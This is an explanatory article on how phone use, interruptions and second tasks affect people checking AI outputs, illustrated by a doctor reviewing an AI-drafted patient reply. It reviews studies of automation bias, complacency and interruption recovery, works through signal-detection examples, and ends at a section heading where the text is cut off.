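# How Phones, Interruptions and Divided Attention Affect Human Checking of AI Outputs

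## What does checking an AI output involve, and what can disturb it?

People check much of what AI systems produce before it takes effect. A programmer reads a proposed change before it enters the code, and a doctor reads a drafted reply before it goes to a patient. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems because technical safeguards leave some risk, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. How much protection a reviewer provides depends partly on what else they are doing at the time.

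A doctor, for example, has four minutes between meetings. Her phone shows an AI-drafted reply to a patient's question about side effects. The draft is courteous and well organised. Its one mistake is to tell the patient to keep taking a blood-pressure tablet that the doctor stopped three weeks ago. The "Send" button is just below the draft, but the patient's record, which would show the mistake, is in another app.

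Software companies now design for moments like this. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) announced a phone version of Codex, an AI agent that writes and runs code, and proposed using it while waiting for coffee, during a commute or after back-to-back meetings. Users can review its outputs and approve its commands. On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026) warned that approving an agent's work while multitasking on a small screen could lead to more errors. The warning is plausible, but Axios gave no data for it. Breaking a check into its parts helps show what data would be needed.

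### The steps of a check

The doctor first has to notice that this draft needs checking. She then has to find evidence from outside the draft, in this case the medication list in the record. Rereading the draft is not enough, because a false sentence reads just as smoothly the second time. She has to hold the draft's claim and the record's entry in mind while she compares them, then decide what to do and do it, which here means correcting the text instead of pressing "Send".

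People often stop before completing the first of these steps. Among the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% said they always verify a language model's output, 51% said they do so selectively, which means deciding each time whether to check, and 11% said they never do. These figures are self-reported, so the true rates of checking may be lower.

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models that choice. In the model, people are less likely to check when the assistant seems more reliable or checking takes more effort, and more likely to check when they are more confident in their own judgement. Trattner has explored the model only in simulation, though its assumptions draw on earlier experiments about reliance on automated aids. Trattner defines a check as a genuine attempt to test a claim against the evidence, even if the person gets it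 wrong, so copying a correct verdict doesn't count. A task is "copyable" if a person can complete it correctly just by accepting a correct verdict, as the doctor can by pressing "Send". Most drafts may well be fine, in which case most of those she approves unread will be fine too, and she will get no sign that she skipped anything.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes verification as pausing before endorsing an output, consulting outside sources, weighing alternative readings and contrary evidence, and revisiting the conclusion when new information arrives. It adds that routine can make verification partly automatic. People who open the record out of habit might therefore check more reliably when busy or distracted than people who decide whether to open it for each draft.

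Gaube and colleagues divide the process slightly differently, into monitoring and intervention. In their account, monitoring requires that the relevant cues be available and that the overseer detect them and interpret them correctly. Intervention requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action with acceptable drawbacks. They do not list working memory, the small store in which people keep information while they use it, as a separate requirement. It should be listed separately in a study of distraction, because much of the trouble probably arises there.

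### Where a phone, an interruption and a second task would do damage

A small screen should mainly make it harder to look for evidence. The draft fills the display, so the doctor has to leave it to open the record, then remember one while she reads the other. The last step is also harder, because correcting a paragraph with two thumbs is more work than sending it as is. And if Trattner's model is right that effort discourages checking, the phone may make her less likely to start.

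An interruption makes a person suspend one task, do another, and then return to the first. If a colleague interrupts the doctor after she has opened the record, she may forget what she read there. Worse, she may return wrongly believing that she had already finished the comparison. The timing of the interruption should matter a good deal, because between two drafts she has nothing in memory for it to disturb.

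A second task during the review divides her attention throughout. If she reads the draft while listening to a conference call, she may not notice that the tablet is worth checking, and if she does check it, the call competes for the memory she needs for the comparison. These predictions come from the structure of the task, and experiments have not supported all of them.

Other conditions often occur alongside these and are easy to mistake for them. The four minutes between meetings put the doctor under time pressure, which shortens every step even if nothing distracts her. Her fatigue at the end of a shift continues after a phone call ends. A reviewer who lacks expertise would miss the error even with no distractions and plenty of time. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, list time constraints, task difficulty, workload and stress as separate factors,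 and note that they can reduce over-reliance on automation as well as worsen it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch errors when they are using a generally reliable system, doing several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. That may well be accurate for hospitals, but it leaves open how much each condition contributes. An experiment on interruptions has a similar problem if it gives everyone the same deadline, because the interrupted group then also has less time to check.

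### Automation bias, complacency and the errors they lead to

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system (not an AI) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Users accepted figures that implied hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud, despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong.

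Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A doctor who checks only one AI draft in fifty against the patient's record, because last month's drafts were all fine, is complacent if the drafts contain more dangerous errors than such spot checks can catch, even if she checks that one carefully. A colleague who reads every draft closely but trusts its statements about medication without checking them against the record shows automation bias.

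Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual one. They report that researchers have disagreed about how to recognise it. Some hold that it can be inferred only after an error has slipped through, which Merritt and colleagues find somewhat circular because it defines the behaviour partly by its supposed result. The alternative is to compare how often people look with how often they should. This is the better standard, since a careless reviewer can be lucky and a careful one can still miss something, but someone has to work out the right rate. Merritt and colleagues also acknowledge that shifting attention away from the automated task may be rational when the system is highly reliable.

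Attention links complacency and bias in people's use of automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that time, concluded that the two overlap and that both occur in experts as well as novices. It also concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention.

Both can lead to either of two errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error is following a wrong recommendation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both errors from a single experiment on prescribing software. Participants overlooked prescribing errors that the software did not flag, and they acted on clinically incorrect alerts. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, interruptions did not affect either error. In the doctor's case, sending the advice about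 the stopped tablet would be a commission error. If the patient had also mentioned chest pain, and the doctor had overlooked it because the system did not mark the message as urgent, that would be an omission error.

### Missing more errors, or objecting less

If distracted reviewers catch fewer errors in an experiment, they may have become worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, or they may tell them apart as well as before but need stronger evidence before they object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to distinguish these explanations when people look for errors in AI outputs.

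The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression, weak or strong, that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to set a bar and object to whatever passes it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two groups. The decision criterion, c, is the height of the bar. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

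d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

In a review of AI outputs, H is the catch rate and F is the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects. Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 10% becomes −1.282.

Now take three invented reviewers. Ana works undisturbed. Ben and Carla are both distracted, and both catch 60% of the errors.

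| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 0.842 + 1.282 ≈ 2.12 | −0.5 × (0.842 − 1.282) ≈ 0.22 |
| Ben | 60% | 3% | 0.253 + 1.881 ≈ 2.13 | −0.5 × (0.253 − 1.881) ≈ 0.81 |
| Carla | 60% | 20% | 0.253 + 0.842 ≈ 1.10 | −0.5 × (0.253 − 0.842) ≈ 0.29 |

Ben distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones as well as Ana does, but he has become less willing to object. Carla's threshold for objecting is close to Ana's, but her sensitivity has fallen by about half. Ben and Carla both catch 60% of errors, so catch rates alone can't show which of these changes has occurred. Researchers also have to include correct outputs and count how often people reject them.

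If Ben's employer persuades him to object more readily, he can return to Ana's catch rate while rejecting about as many correct outputs as she does, some 10%. Carla can also reach 80% by lowering her bar, but she would then reject 40% of correct outputs (Z(F) would be 0.842 − 1.095, or −0.253). Encouragement will therefore not help Carla much, and she needs the distraction removed or better evidence to work from.

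The two measures can't distinguish skipping outputs from judging them poorly. If a reviewer, Dev, approves a quarter of all outputs unread and judges the rest exactly as Ana does, he catches 60% of errors, with 7.5% false alarms. That gives a d' of about 1.69 and a c of about 0.59. These scores suggest that Dev is worse than Ana at telling errors from correct outputs and more reluctant to flag an output, but he judged the outputs he read as well as she did. Only a record of which outputs he opened would reveal the skipping.

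In their own experiment, Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help based on GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had calibrated to be right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity (d') did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a plain recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower than those without AI, meaning they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Prior knowledge of the task was associated with higher sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. Because a "hit" meant spotting a theme rather than catching an AI error, the experiment does not show whether recommendations make people better or worse at rejecting bad outputs.

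### Three kinds of evidence

Direct tests, in which people review AI outputs that contain known errors, can provide the strongest evidence. One comes close to the doctor's situation. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians dealt with the errors insufficiently. But the study was cross-sectional, and it does not estimate how many more errors they would have let through if they had been interrupted or given a second task. To estimate that, a direct test would need to vary the distraction and keep everything else the same.

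Researchers have varied distraction more often in tests of older automation, such as autopilots, monitoring displays and prescribing alerts. These tests can show how people divide their attention between a machine and their other work, and there is little reason to think this changes completely with a language model. The size of an effect is harder to carry over. Gaube and colleagues observe that overseers of AI often have to interpret probabilistic, shifting signals, whereas older systems gave deterministic ones. A person can see when a gauge is outside its normal range, but the doctor's draft looks the same whether the tablet is current or has been stopped.

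Experiments on memory, reading or driving that involve no automation provide evidence about individual steps of a check. For example, if people lose their place in a task after an interruption, there is reason to expect the doctor to lose hers when comparing the draft with the record. But these experiments cannot show what share of AI errors people catch, because the participants had no system whose past reliability might have led them to skip checking.

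## Does a second task make people miss automation errors?

Much of the case against reviewers multitasking goes back to Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reported two experiments in which 40 people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In one experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for faults. They were poor at noticing the software's failures if its reliability stayed constant. In the other experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they noticed the software's failures very efficiently.

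### The simulated cockpit

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the full procedure and reports results from 24 adults who did all three tasks. The screen showed four gauges whose pointers wobbled around the centre. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer shifted off centre to signal a malfunction. Usually the software detected the malfunction, lit a red warning and corrected the fault in four seconds. When the software missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

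For some participants, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. After the fourth block, the alternating group was catching more than 80% of the failures the software missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but still did not catch up with the alternating group.

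Detection fell sharply only when people had other work and software of constant reliability monitored the gauges. Both groups had found most malfunctions earlier, when they steered, managed fuel and monitored the gauges by hand. People using the software also noticed shifted pointers when they had nothing else to do.

Two details of the design limit what we can conclude from this. First, participants were told to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, which gave them a reason to favour the extra tasks, although they were also warned that the software was imperfect and needed supervision. Second, the ten-second window makes detection depend on how often people look at the gauges. Someone who looks every ten seconds and recognises a fault at once will catch them all, while someone who looks every thirty seconds will catch about a third, however alert they are when they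 look.

The 1992 report also contains an experiment on practice, in which another 24 people did the three tasks by hand, then with software doing one of them, then by hand again, and repeated the cycle four times. When the software took over the steering, participants at first spotted gauge faults more accurately than when they steered by hand, but this advantage faded over the four cycles. Each group had only six people, but the result suggests that people can learn to watch gauges and steer at once. Supervising software that watches the gauges seems to be different, because practice makes steering easier but doesn't give people a reason to look at a gauge that the software seems to be handling. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which would fit its finding that experts are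 complacent too. The review also found automation bias in both teams and individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

### When the machine rarely fails

Software that misses one malfunction in eight is much less reliable than a modern autopilot. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) used more realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew a manual flight task while monitoring several aircraft displays, and the researchers also tested whether they would detect a single failure over three sessions. Participants monitored worse when the system was more reliable, as they gained experience with it, and when the display was harder to monitor.

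Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, covers much the same ground. It also found that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often were poorer monitors overall. On the more demanding displays, performance kept falling as experience grew. Everyone in this research had to do the flight task, so the results can't show how much better they would have monitored without that task.

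In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 participants each watch three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, under both low and high workload. Participants detected fewer of the automation's failures when the workload was high. Raising the workload is slightly different from adding a second task, because a single job can also become busier, but the result is consistent with a second task making people miss more errors.

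The type of failure also mattered. An automation miss is when the display fails to report a real problem, and an automation false alarm is when it reports a problem that does not exist. Participants overlooked automation misses about 2.5 times as often as automation false alarms. A likely reason is that even a false alarm gives people something to look into, whereas a miss leaves them to find the problem without a prompt.

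### Too little attention, or a reasonable bet?

These results have two possible explanations. The steering and fuel tasks may take up so much attention that people have too little left to notice a pointer or work out what it means. Or people may reasonably choose to check the gauges less often, because each look takes time away from steering and seldom reveals a failure. The more reliable of the constant settings left two failures in every ten-minute block, so a participant who looked every ten seconds would look 60 times to find both.

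The bet can be written down. A check is worth making when

p × q × L > k

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the cost of letting the error through, and k is the cost of checking, including whatever else the person could have done with the time.

Suppose that one in 50 of the doctor's AI drafts contains an error, that each error she misses takes her 200 minutes to fix later, and that her checks catch 90% of errors. A check then saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 200 = 3.6 minutes, so it is worth doing if it takes two. If urgent work makes each minute of her time twice as valuable, the check uses the equivalent of four ordinary minutes, and she does better to skip it. If she instead has no urgent work but is listening to a conference call that halves her chance of spotting the error, the check saves 1.8 minutes and still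 takes two, so again she does better to skip it.

A second task can raise k, lower q, or do both, so the two explanations are more compatible than they look. Someone who is short of attention has less reason to start a check. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose harms and benefits are counted. The patient bears most of the harm from bad advice, so a check that is a poor use of the doctor's time may still be well worth making.

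The two explanations make different predictions. If people are choosing sensibly where to look, they should check reliable machines less often, check more often after seeing one fail, and return to the gauges when the other task stops mattering. They should also notice a fault when they look at it. If people don't have enough attention for both tasks, a harder second task should make them miss more faults even when it is no more important than an easy one, and they may look directly at a fault without noticing it. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by keeping the second task equally hard and changing only the reward for doing it well. None of the experiments above did this.

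Their results still count against the simplest version of each explanation. In the 1992 experiment, the constant and alternating groups had the same steering and fuel tasks, but only one group missed most failures, so a shortage of attention alone can't explain the result. Sensible betting doesn't fully explain it either. Participants whose software left seven failures in every block had far more reason to look than those whose software left two, yet the two subgroups did not differ significantly, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. With 24 people spread over four versions, the experiment could have missed a real difference. Foroughi and colleagues had a larger sample and tracked people's eyes. Their participants looked about equally at all three displays and detected failures at much the same rate on each, although a sensible bettor would have watched the 70% display most closely.

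Perhaps they had not worked out how reliable each display was. Learning a machine's reliability is hard even under good conditions. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed three experiments in which students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After every decision, the students found out whether the adviser had been right and estimated its future accuracy. Their estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it, and the adviser's latest performance swayed them strongly. A busy person watching gauges learns less than these students did, because they can't take into account the failures they miss.

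Bailey and Scerbo's results fit the betting explanation better, since their participants did relax as the system became more reliable. Most plausibly, people adjust to a machine's record, but crudely, judging the system as a whole more than its parts. A second task then gives them something else to do with their time.

### Errors without a second task

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reports that the prevailing view among human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, was that automation bias occurs only when people have a second task. If so, a reviewer who put everything else aside would be safe from it. Lyell and Coiera screened 890 papers published between 1983 and 2015 and found 40 that met their criteria, six of them from health care. To qualify, a study had to give participants the means to verify the automation and to do the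 task without it.

Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people who had only one task. Those tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and verifying the machine's answer was complicated. A radiologist reading a mammogram on which software has marked suspicious areas has a single task of this kind, because deciding whether the software has missed something means examining the whole image again. Lyell and Coiera therefore proposed that the load of the decision matters, whether it comes from another task or from the difficulty of checking.

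The review shows that automation bias can also occur when people are not multitasking. It does not show that multitasking is harmless, and few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

The prescribing experiment mentioned earlier shows this with a proper control. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed how 120 medical students in their last two years of study used a simulated prescribing system, excluding scenarios in which the experimenters had interrupted them. The students had no time limit and no competing task. In each scenario they had to prescribe a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The system included a standard drug reference, and the students knew that the alerts could be wrong and that the reference took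 precedence over them.

Some scenarios had no alerts, and others had correct ones. In the rest, the software did not flag the dangerous medicine and raised an alert about a harmless one, so that a student could make an omission error, a commission error or both.

Students given incorrect alerts were less likely to open the reference entry for the dangerous medicine than they were with no alerts. In scenarios where they opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time on the task reading it without alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Every student worked under all of these conditions, so differences between careful and careless people are unlikely to explain the fall. The evidence that reduced checking caused errors is weaker. Students who did not open the relevant entry generally made more errors, but they may also have differed in knowledge or diligence. Lyell,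 Magrabi and Coiera think the reduced checking very likely caused errors, which is reasonable because the entry contained the answer.

The same experiment only partly supports the idea that people miss automation errors because verification is difficult. Simple scenarios had three medicines and three facts about the patient that might matter, such as allergies or test results, while complex ones had eight medicines and nine facts. Students spent 33.6% of their time in the reference in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. Based on the median time for each kind of scenario, that is very roughly 18 seconds of reading per medicine in simple scenarios and 8 seconds in complex ones. Yet students were no less likely to open the entries that mattered in complex scenarios, and complexity did not increase errors from automation bias. The researchers call this puzzling and suggest that even the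 simple scenarios may have been complex enough to produce the full bias.

Their measurements of cognitive load also fit poorly with the proposal. In a 2018 analysis, which the later paper summarises, the same team tested whether high load caused the errors. Students who made omission errors had experienced lower load than those who avoided them, while load made no difference to commission errors.

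This contradicts the 2017 proposal less than it seems to, because a task can demand a lot of effort that a person doesn't make. A student who assumes there is no error because the software flags none finds the task easy because she has skipped the hard part. Low load during a review may therefore be a sign that someone has stopped checking, and a reviewer's report that the work felt easy does not show that they had spare capacity and used it well.

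### Looking but not seeing

Some of the prescribing students opened the reference and still made errors. With incorrect alerts, 46% missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the entry that would have revealed the problem, compared with 35% without alerts. Nearly half of those who consulted the entry contradicting a false alert still followed the alert.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had seen something similar in engineering students who supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Students could verify it by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs, each of which then appeared for ten seconds. As small side tasks, they also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

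The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until late in the fourth 40-minute block, when it got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, although they had all received explicit warnings to check. A control group of 14 did the same side jobs without the aid, and 13 of them diagnosed that fault correctly. As in the cockpit, the extra work generally did not stop people from finding the answer when they had to do it themselves.

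Eleven of the 18 people who made the error had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Only the other seven had checked incompletely, although earlier research from the same group had suggested that incomplete checks caused most such errors. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways to make the error. A person can stop checking too early, notice the contradiction but side with the machine, or open the evidence without taking it in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing".

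The time students spent on each reading helps to tell these apart. While the aid was right, the students who would later miss the error spent about as long on each reading as those who would catch it. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down, while the others went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace. A student who noticed the conflict and weighed it would probably have paused, so it seems more likely that many of the 11 never noticed it.

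This is hard to explain as a reasonable bet, because the students had already made the clicks and taken the time to check, and gained nothing from it. They did save effort in other ways. Over the three blocks with the aid, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, while still opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They also skipped more steps when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. They seem to have trimmed the routine sensibly at first, and some of them seem to have ended up carrying out the steps without really checking.

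Among the prescribing students, 35% missed the danger even with no alerts, so people also overlook or misunderstand things when no automation is misleading them. Some of these students may have read the entry carefully and not grasped that it applied to their patient. Wrong alerts might explain only the rise from 35% to 46%, and even that comparison is loose because the students chose which entries to open.

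### From gauges to drafts and code

A reader of AI-generated text has a large advantage over the participants in the cockpit, because the text stays available. The doctor can take a phone call, come back and find the mistaken sentence where it was, whereas a participant who looked away for ten seconds could miss the fault for good. The part of the multitasking effect that comes from looking away at the wrong moment should therefore largely disappear, provided that the doctor does come back and read the draft. She might still never start the check, or do it without taking anything in.

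The capsule and the prescribing system are better models of those risks than the gauges. In both, a person received a plausible answer and had to open something else to test it, as the doctor has to open the medication list. A record of what reviewers open would identify someone like Dev, who approved a quarter of outputs unread, but 11 of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis would appear to have done everything required.

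Language models resemble the alternating software in that their accuracy varies with the question, but this variation is unlikely to keep reviewers alert. In the cockpit, anyone who looked could see a failure, and a correct response brought the pointer straight back to the centre, so people could learn that the software had been failing more often. A doctor who approves a wrong sentence about a tablet gets no such feedback. Without a later complaint or a second reader, she may not notice that a week's drafts were worse than usual.

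For programmers reviewing code, automated tests resemble the warning lights because a failed test shows where to look. A silent defect, which triggers no warning and passes the checks provided, resembles the automation misses that Foroughi and colleagues' participants often overlooked. Reviewers will probably do worse on silent defects than on flagged code. The ratio of 2.5 comes from displays and should not be applied to code review, because finding a faulty line takes knowledge and reasoning that spotting a change on a display may not.

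The cockpit is a closer comparison when someone watches an AI agent while doing their own work. Nearly all the commands and results that scroll past are unremarkable, and the person has to notice a wrong one before the agent builds on it. The log may record the error, but the agent may already have deleted a file by the time the person reads it.

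## Does an interruption spoil a check that is under way?

Suppose a colleague asks the doctor about a blood result while she is comparing the patient's record with the draft, and she returns to her phone two minutes later. She can concentrate fully before and after the interruption, so any harm must come from what she forgets while she is away or from how she resumes the task. In laboratory experiments, people lose their place after interruptions of only a few seconds. Whether they also miss more errors is less certain, partly because they can often work out from the screen where they left off.

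### Losing one's place

One explanation is the memory-for-goals model, which Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton published in 2002. *A systematic review of the psychological literature on interruption*, by Li, Magrabi and Coiera, summarises its main ideas. Each goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what a person does. When the colleague speaks, dealing with the blood result becomes the doctor's most active goal, and her goal of comparing the draft with the medication list gradually fades. To resume, she needs a cue that she associates with the faded goal to reactivate it. The cue can be internal, as when finishing one step of a routine brings the next to mind. It can also be something she sees, and a record still open at the medication list may be enough.

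Resuming can go wrong in several ways. The doctor may need time to get going again, a delay psychologists call the resumption lag. If the interrupting task resembled her own, she may confuse the two and look for a tablet that belongs to her colleague's patient. She may restart at the wrong step, or never restart. Li and colleagues cite a study in which emergency doctors failed to return to 19% of their interrupted tasks. If she comes back wrongly believing that she has finished the comparison, she will send the draft, which is worse than leaving it unsent.

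Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested how short an interruption can be and still make people lose their place. Their 300 students repeated a cycle of seven decisions about characters on a screen, in the order given by the word UNRAVEL. At U they decided whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at N whether a letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet. They could see the rules on a sheet of paper, but they had to remember which step came next, because nothing showed it and every display allowed all seven decisions. About once every six steps, a short string of characters replaced the display, and the student had to type it before carrying on.

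Interruptions that required typing four characters lasted 4.4 seconds on average. Students then performed the wrong step 5.8% of the time on the first step afterwards, compared with 1.8% on later steps. When the interruption required typing two characters, it lasted 2.8 seconds, and the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. Both effects were gone by the second step. A brief interruption therefore roughly doubled or tripled the risk of losing one's place, but students still resumed at the right step about 94% to 96% of the time.

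Fading memory alone can't explain this, because an ordinary step also took about 2.8 seconds. The students' memory of their place had no more time to fade during the shorter interruption than during normal work. Altmann and colleagues suggest that concentrating on one step helps to activate the next, and that even a brief interruption stops this.

Students who resumed at the right step made the decision there as accurately as usual. If the same is true of the doctor, she will be as able as ever to see that the draft and the record disagree, but she may skip the comparison because she thinks she has already made it. Her results would then resemble those of Dev, who judged outputs well when he read them but left some unread. She also might not notice that anything was wrong. The students spent only about 0.3 seconds more than usual on the first step after the longer interruptions, and no extra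 time after the shorter ones.

However, the tripled error rate probably overstates how much interruptions endanger a check. After the longer interruptions, students more often repeated the step they had just done than skipped one, while in uninterrupted work skipping was more common. Of these two mistakes, only skipping can let an error through, since a doctor who compares the same tablet twice just loses a few seconds.

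### The closest direct test

The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, in which 120 medical students used a simulated prescribing system, also tested interruptions. Each student completed nine scenarios, three under each of the three alert conditions: one simple, one complex, and one simple with an interruption.

The interruption came while the student was viewing drug information, when a check would be under way. It required the student to find three pieces of information, remember them and use them to calculate a dose before returning to the prescription. The memory-for-goals model would predict trouble because the interruption came in the middle of a step, took up working memory and resembled the main task.

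The table shows the share of students who made each error in the simple scenarios.

| Error | Uninterrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | 45.8% | 54.8% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine, correct alerts | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine, incorrect alerts | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| Followed a false alert | 69.2% | 59.5% |

With incorrect alerts, the interruption made no difference to omission errors. Commission errors fell by 9.7 percentage points, which may be due to chance (p = 0.08). Students who lost their place in a drug entry may also have read it again and noticed that the alert was wrong. Without alerts, the share of dangerous medicines that students missed was about nine percentage points higher after an interruption, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

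### How much the null result rules out

The researchers recruited enough students to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 points or more between incorrect alerts and no alerts. They then adopted a stricter threshold for significance because they were testing five hypotheses. They could easily have missed a smaller effect of interruptions.

We can roughly estimate the effect of interruption on omission errors by treating the interrupted and uninterrupted results as coming from separate groups. With incorrect alerts, the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 10 points to an increase of about 10 points, which is reasonable evidence against a large effect. Without alerts, it runs from a decrease of about 5 points to an increase of about 23 points, which is consistent with anything from a small benefit to serious harm.

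The high error rates also left few successful checks for interruptions to spoil. With incorrect alerts, only about one student in five caught the dangerous medicine even without an interruption. If interruptions ruined a quarter of the checks that would have succeeded, omission errors would rise from 79.2% to 84.4%, which this experiment would probably not have detected. Without alerts, the same damage would raise omission errors from 45.8% to 59.4%. The researchers saw a rise to 54.8%, which is what we would expect if interruptions ruined about one successful check in six.

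The interrupted and uninterrupted scenarios are also not fully comparable. Students triggered the interruption by opening the drug information, so those who never looked anything up were not interrupted. The researchers excluded 36 such cases without alerts, 22 with correct alerts and 4 with incorrect alerts from the interruption analysis. The interrupted results therefore come only from scenarios in which the student consulted the reference, while the uninterrupted results include some in which the student did not. Comparing each student with themselves doesn't fully solve this, because the same student may look something up in one scenario and not in the next.

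Students who did not open the relevant entry generally made more errors, so the exclusions probably make interruptions look less harmful than they were. Suppose that 30% of students also ignored the reference in the uninterrupted scenario without alerts, and that 60% of them missed the danger. Those who consulted it would then have missed about 40%, and an interruption would have raised the share of dangers missed by about 15 percentage points instead of nine. The 60% is invented, so this shows only the direction and possible size of the bias. The bias matters much less for the scenarios with incorrect alerts, where the researchers excluded only four cases.

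Another explanation the researchers offer is that the screen helped the students to recover. Partly completed orders stayed visible, and the students had plenty of time to remember what they were doing and could reopen the drug reference. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 32 hospital doctors, Magrabi, Li and colleagues (2010) also detected no effect of interruptions on prescribing errors. They too thought that cues on the screen might have helped, and they called for further experiments before anyone ruled out an effect.

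### How people recover

Nicholas and Cohen (2016), in *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, recorded what people do when they return to evidence that is still available. Their 159 students chose between four gambles, each with four possible payouts, and had to click on each payout to see it. In half the rounds, they had to stop for eight seconds to check multiplications or judge whether a rotated letter R was a mirror image.

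After an interruption, students looked up more payouts than they did in the same part of an uninterrupted round, but fewer than in a whole uninterrupted round. Many went back to the top left corner, where they usually began. They seem to have partly started again while remembering some of what they had seen. Their choices were no worse. Nicholas and Cohen calculated that the results were about three to five times as likely if interruptions had no effect on the choices as if they had one.

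The students made up for the interruption with extra time and clicks. The doctor can do the same if she has time left. But with four minutes between meetings, two of them already spent on the blood result, she may not be able to reread the record, and the interruption could then cause an error. Altmann and colleagues note that interruptions in earlier research usually slowed people down without causing errors, possibly because many of those experiments used richer displays from which people could reconstruct what they were doing.

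People do not always need to reopen the evidence after an interruption, though. In *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022) asked trainee doctors in Saudi Arabia to diagnose written cases. In the first experiment, 42 trainees could reread the whole case after solving a puzzle or anagram, and the interruption did not reduce their accuracy. In the second, 78 trainees read the patient's history on one page and the examination and test results on the next, and could not go back. Between the pages, the interrupted group had to answer a realistic request, such as an intern's question about another patient. They took longer than the control group but were just as accurate, scoring 0.95 out of 2 compared with the control group's 0.94. In the third, the researchers told 30 trainees that they were falling behind schedule, and interruptions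 again did not reduce accuracy.

These results count against the idea that people recover only because they can look again. There are two reasons not to apply them directly to the doctor's check. The interruption in the second and third experiments came at a natural break between two bodies of information. The trainees may also have formed a provisional diagnosis from the history, as Alajaji and colleagues suggest, and a diagnosis is easy to remember through an interruption. But someone checking a draft needs to remember particular details, such as which tablet the record lists as stopped and which sentences they have already compared with it.

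### Nurses who missed planted errors

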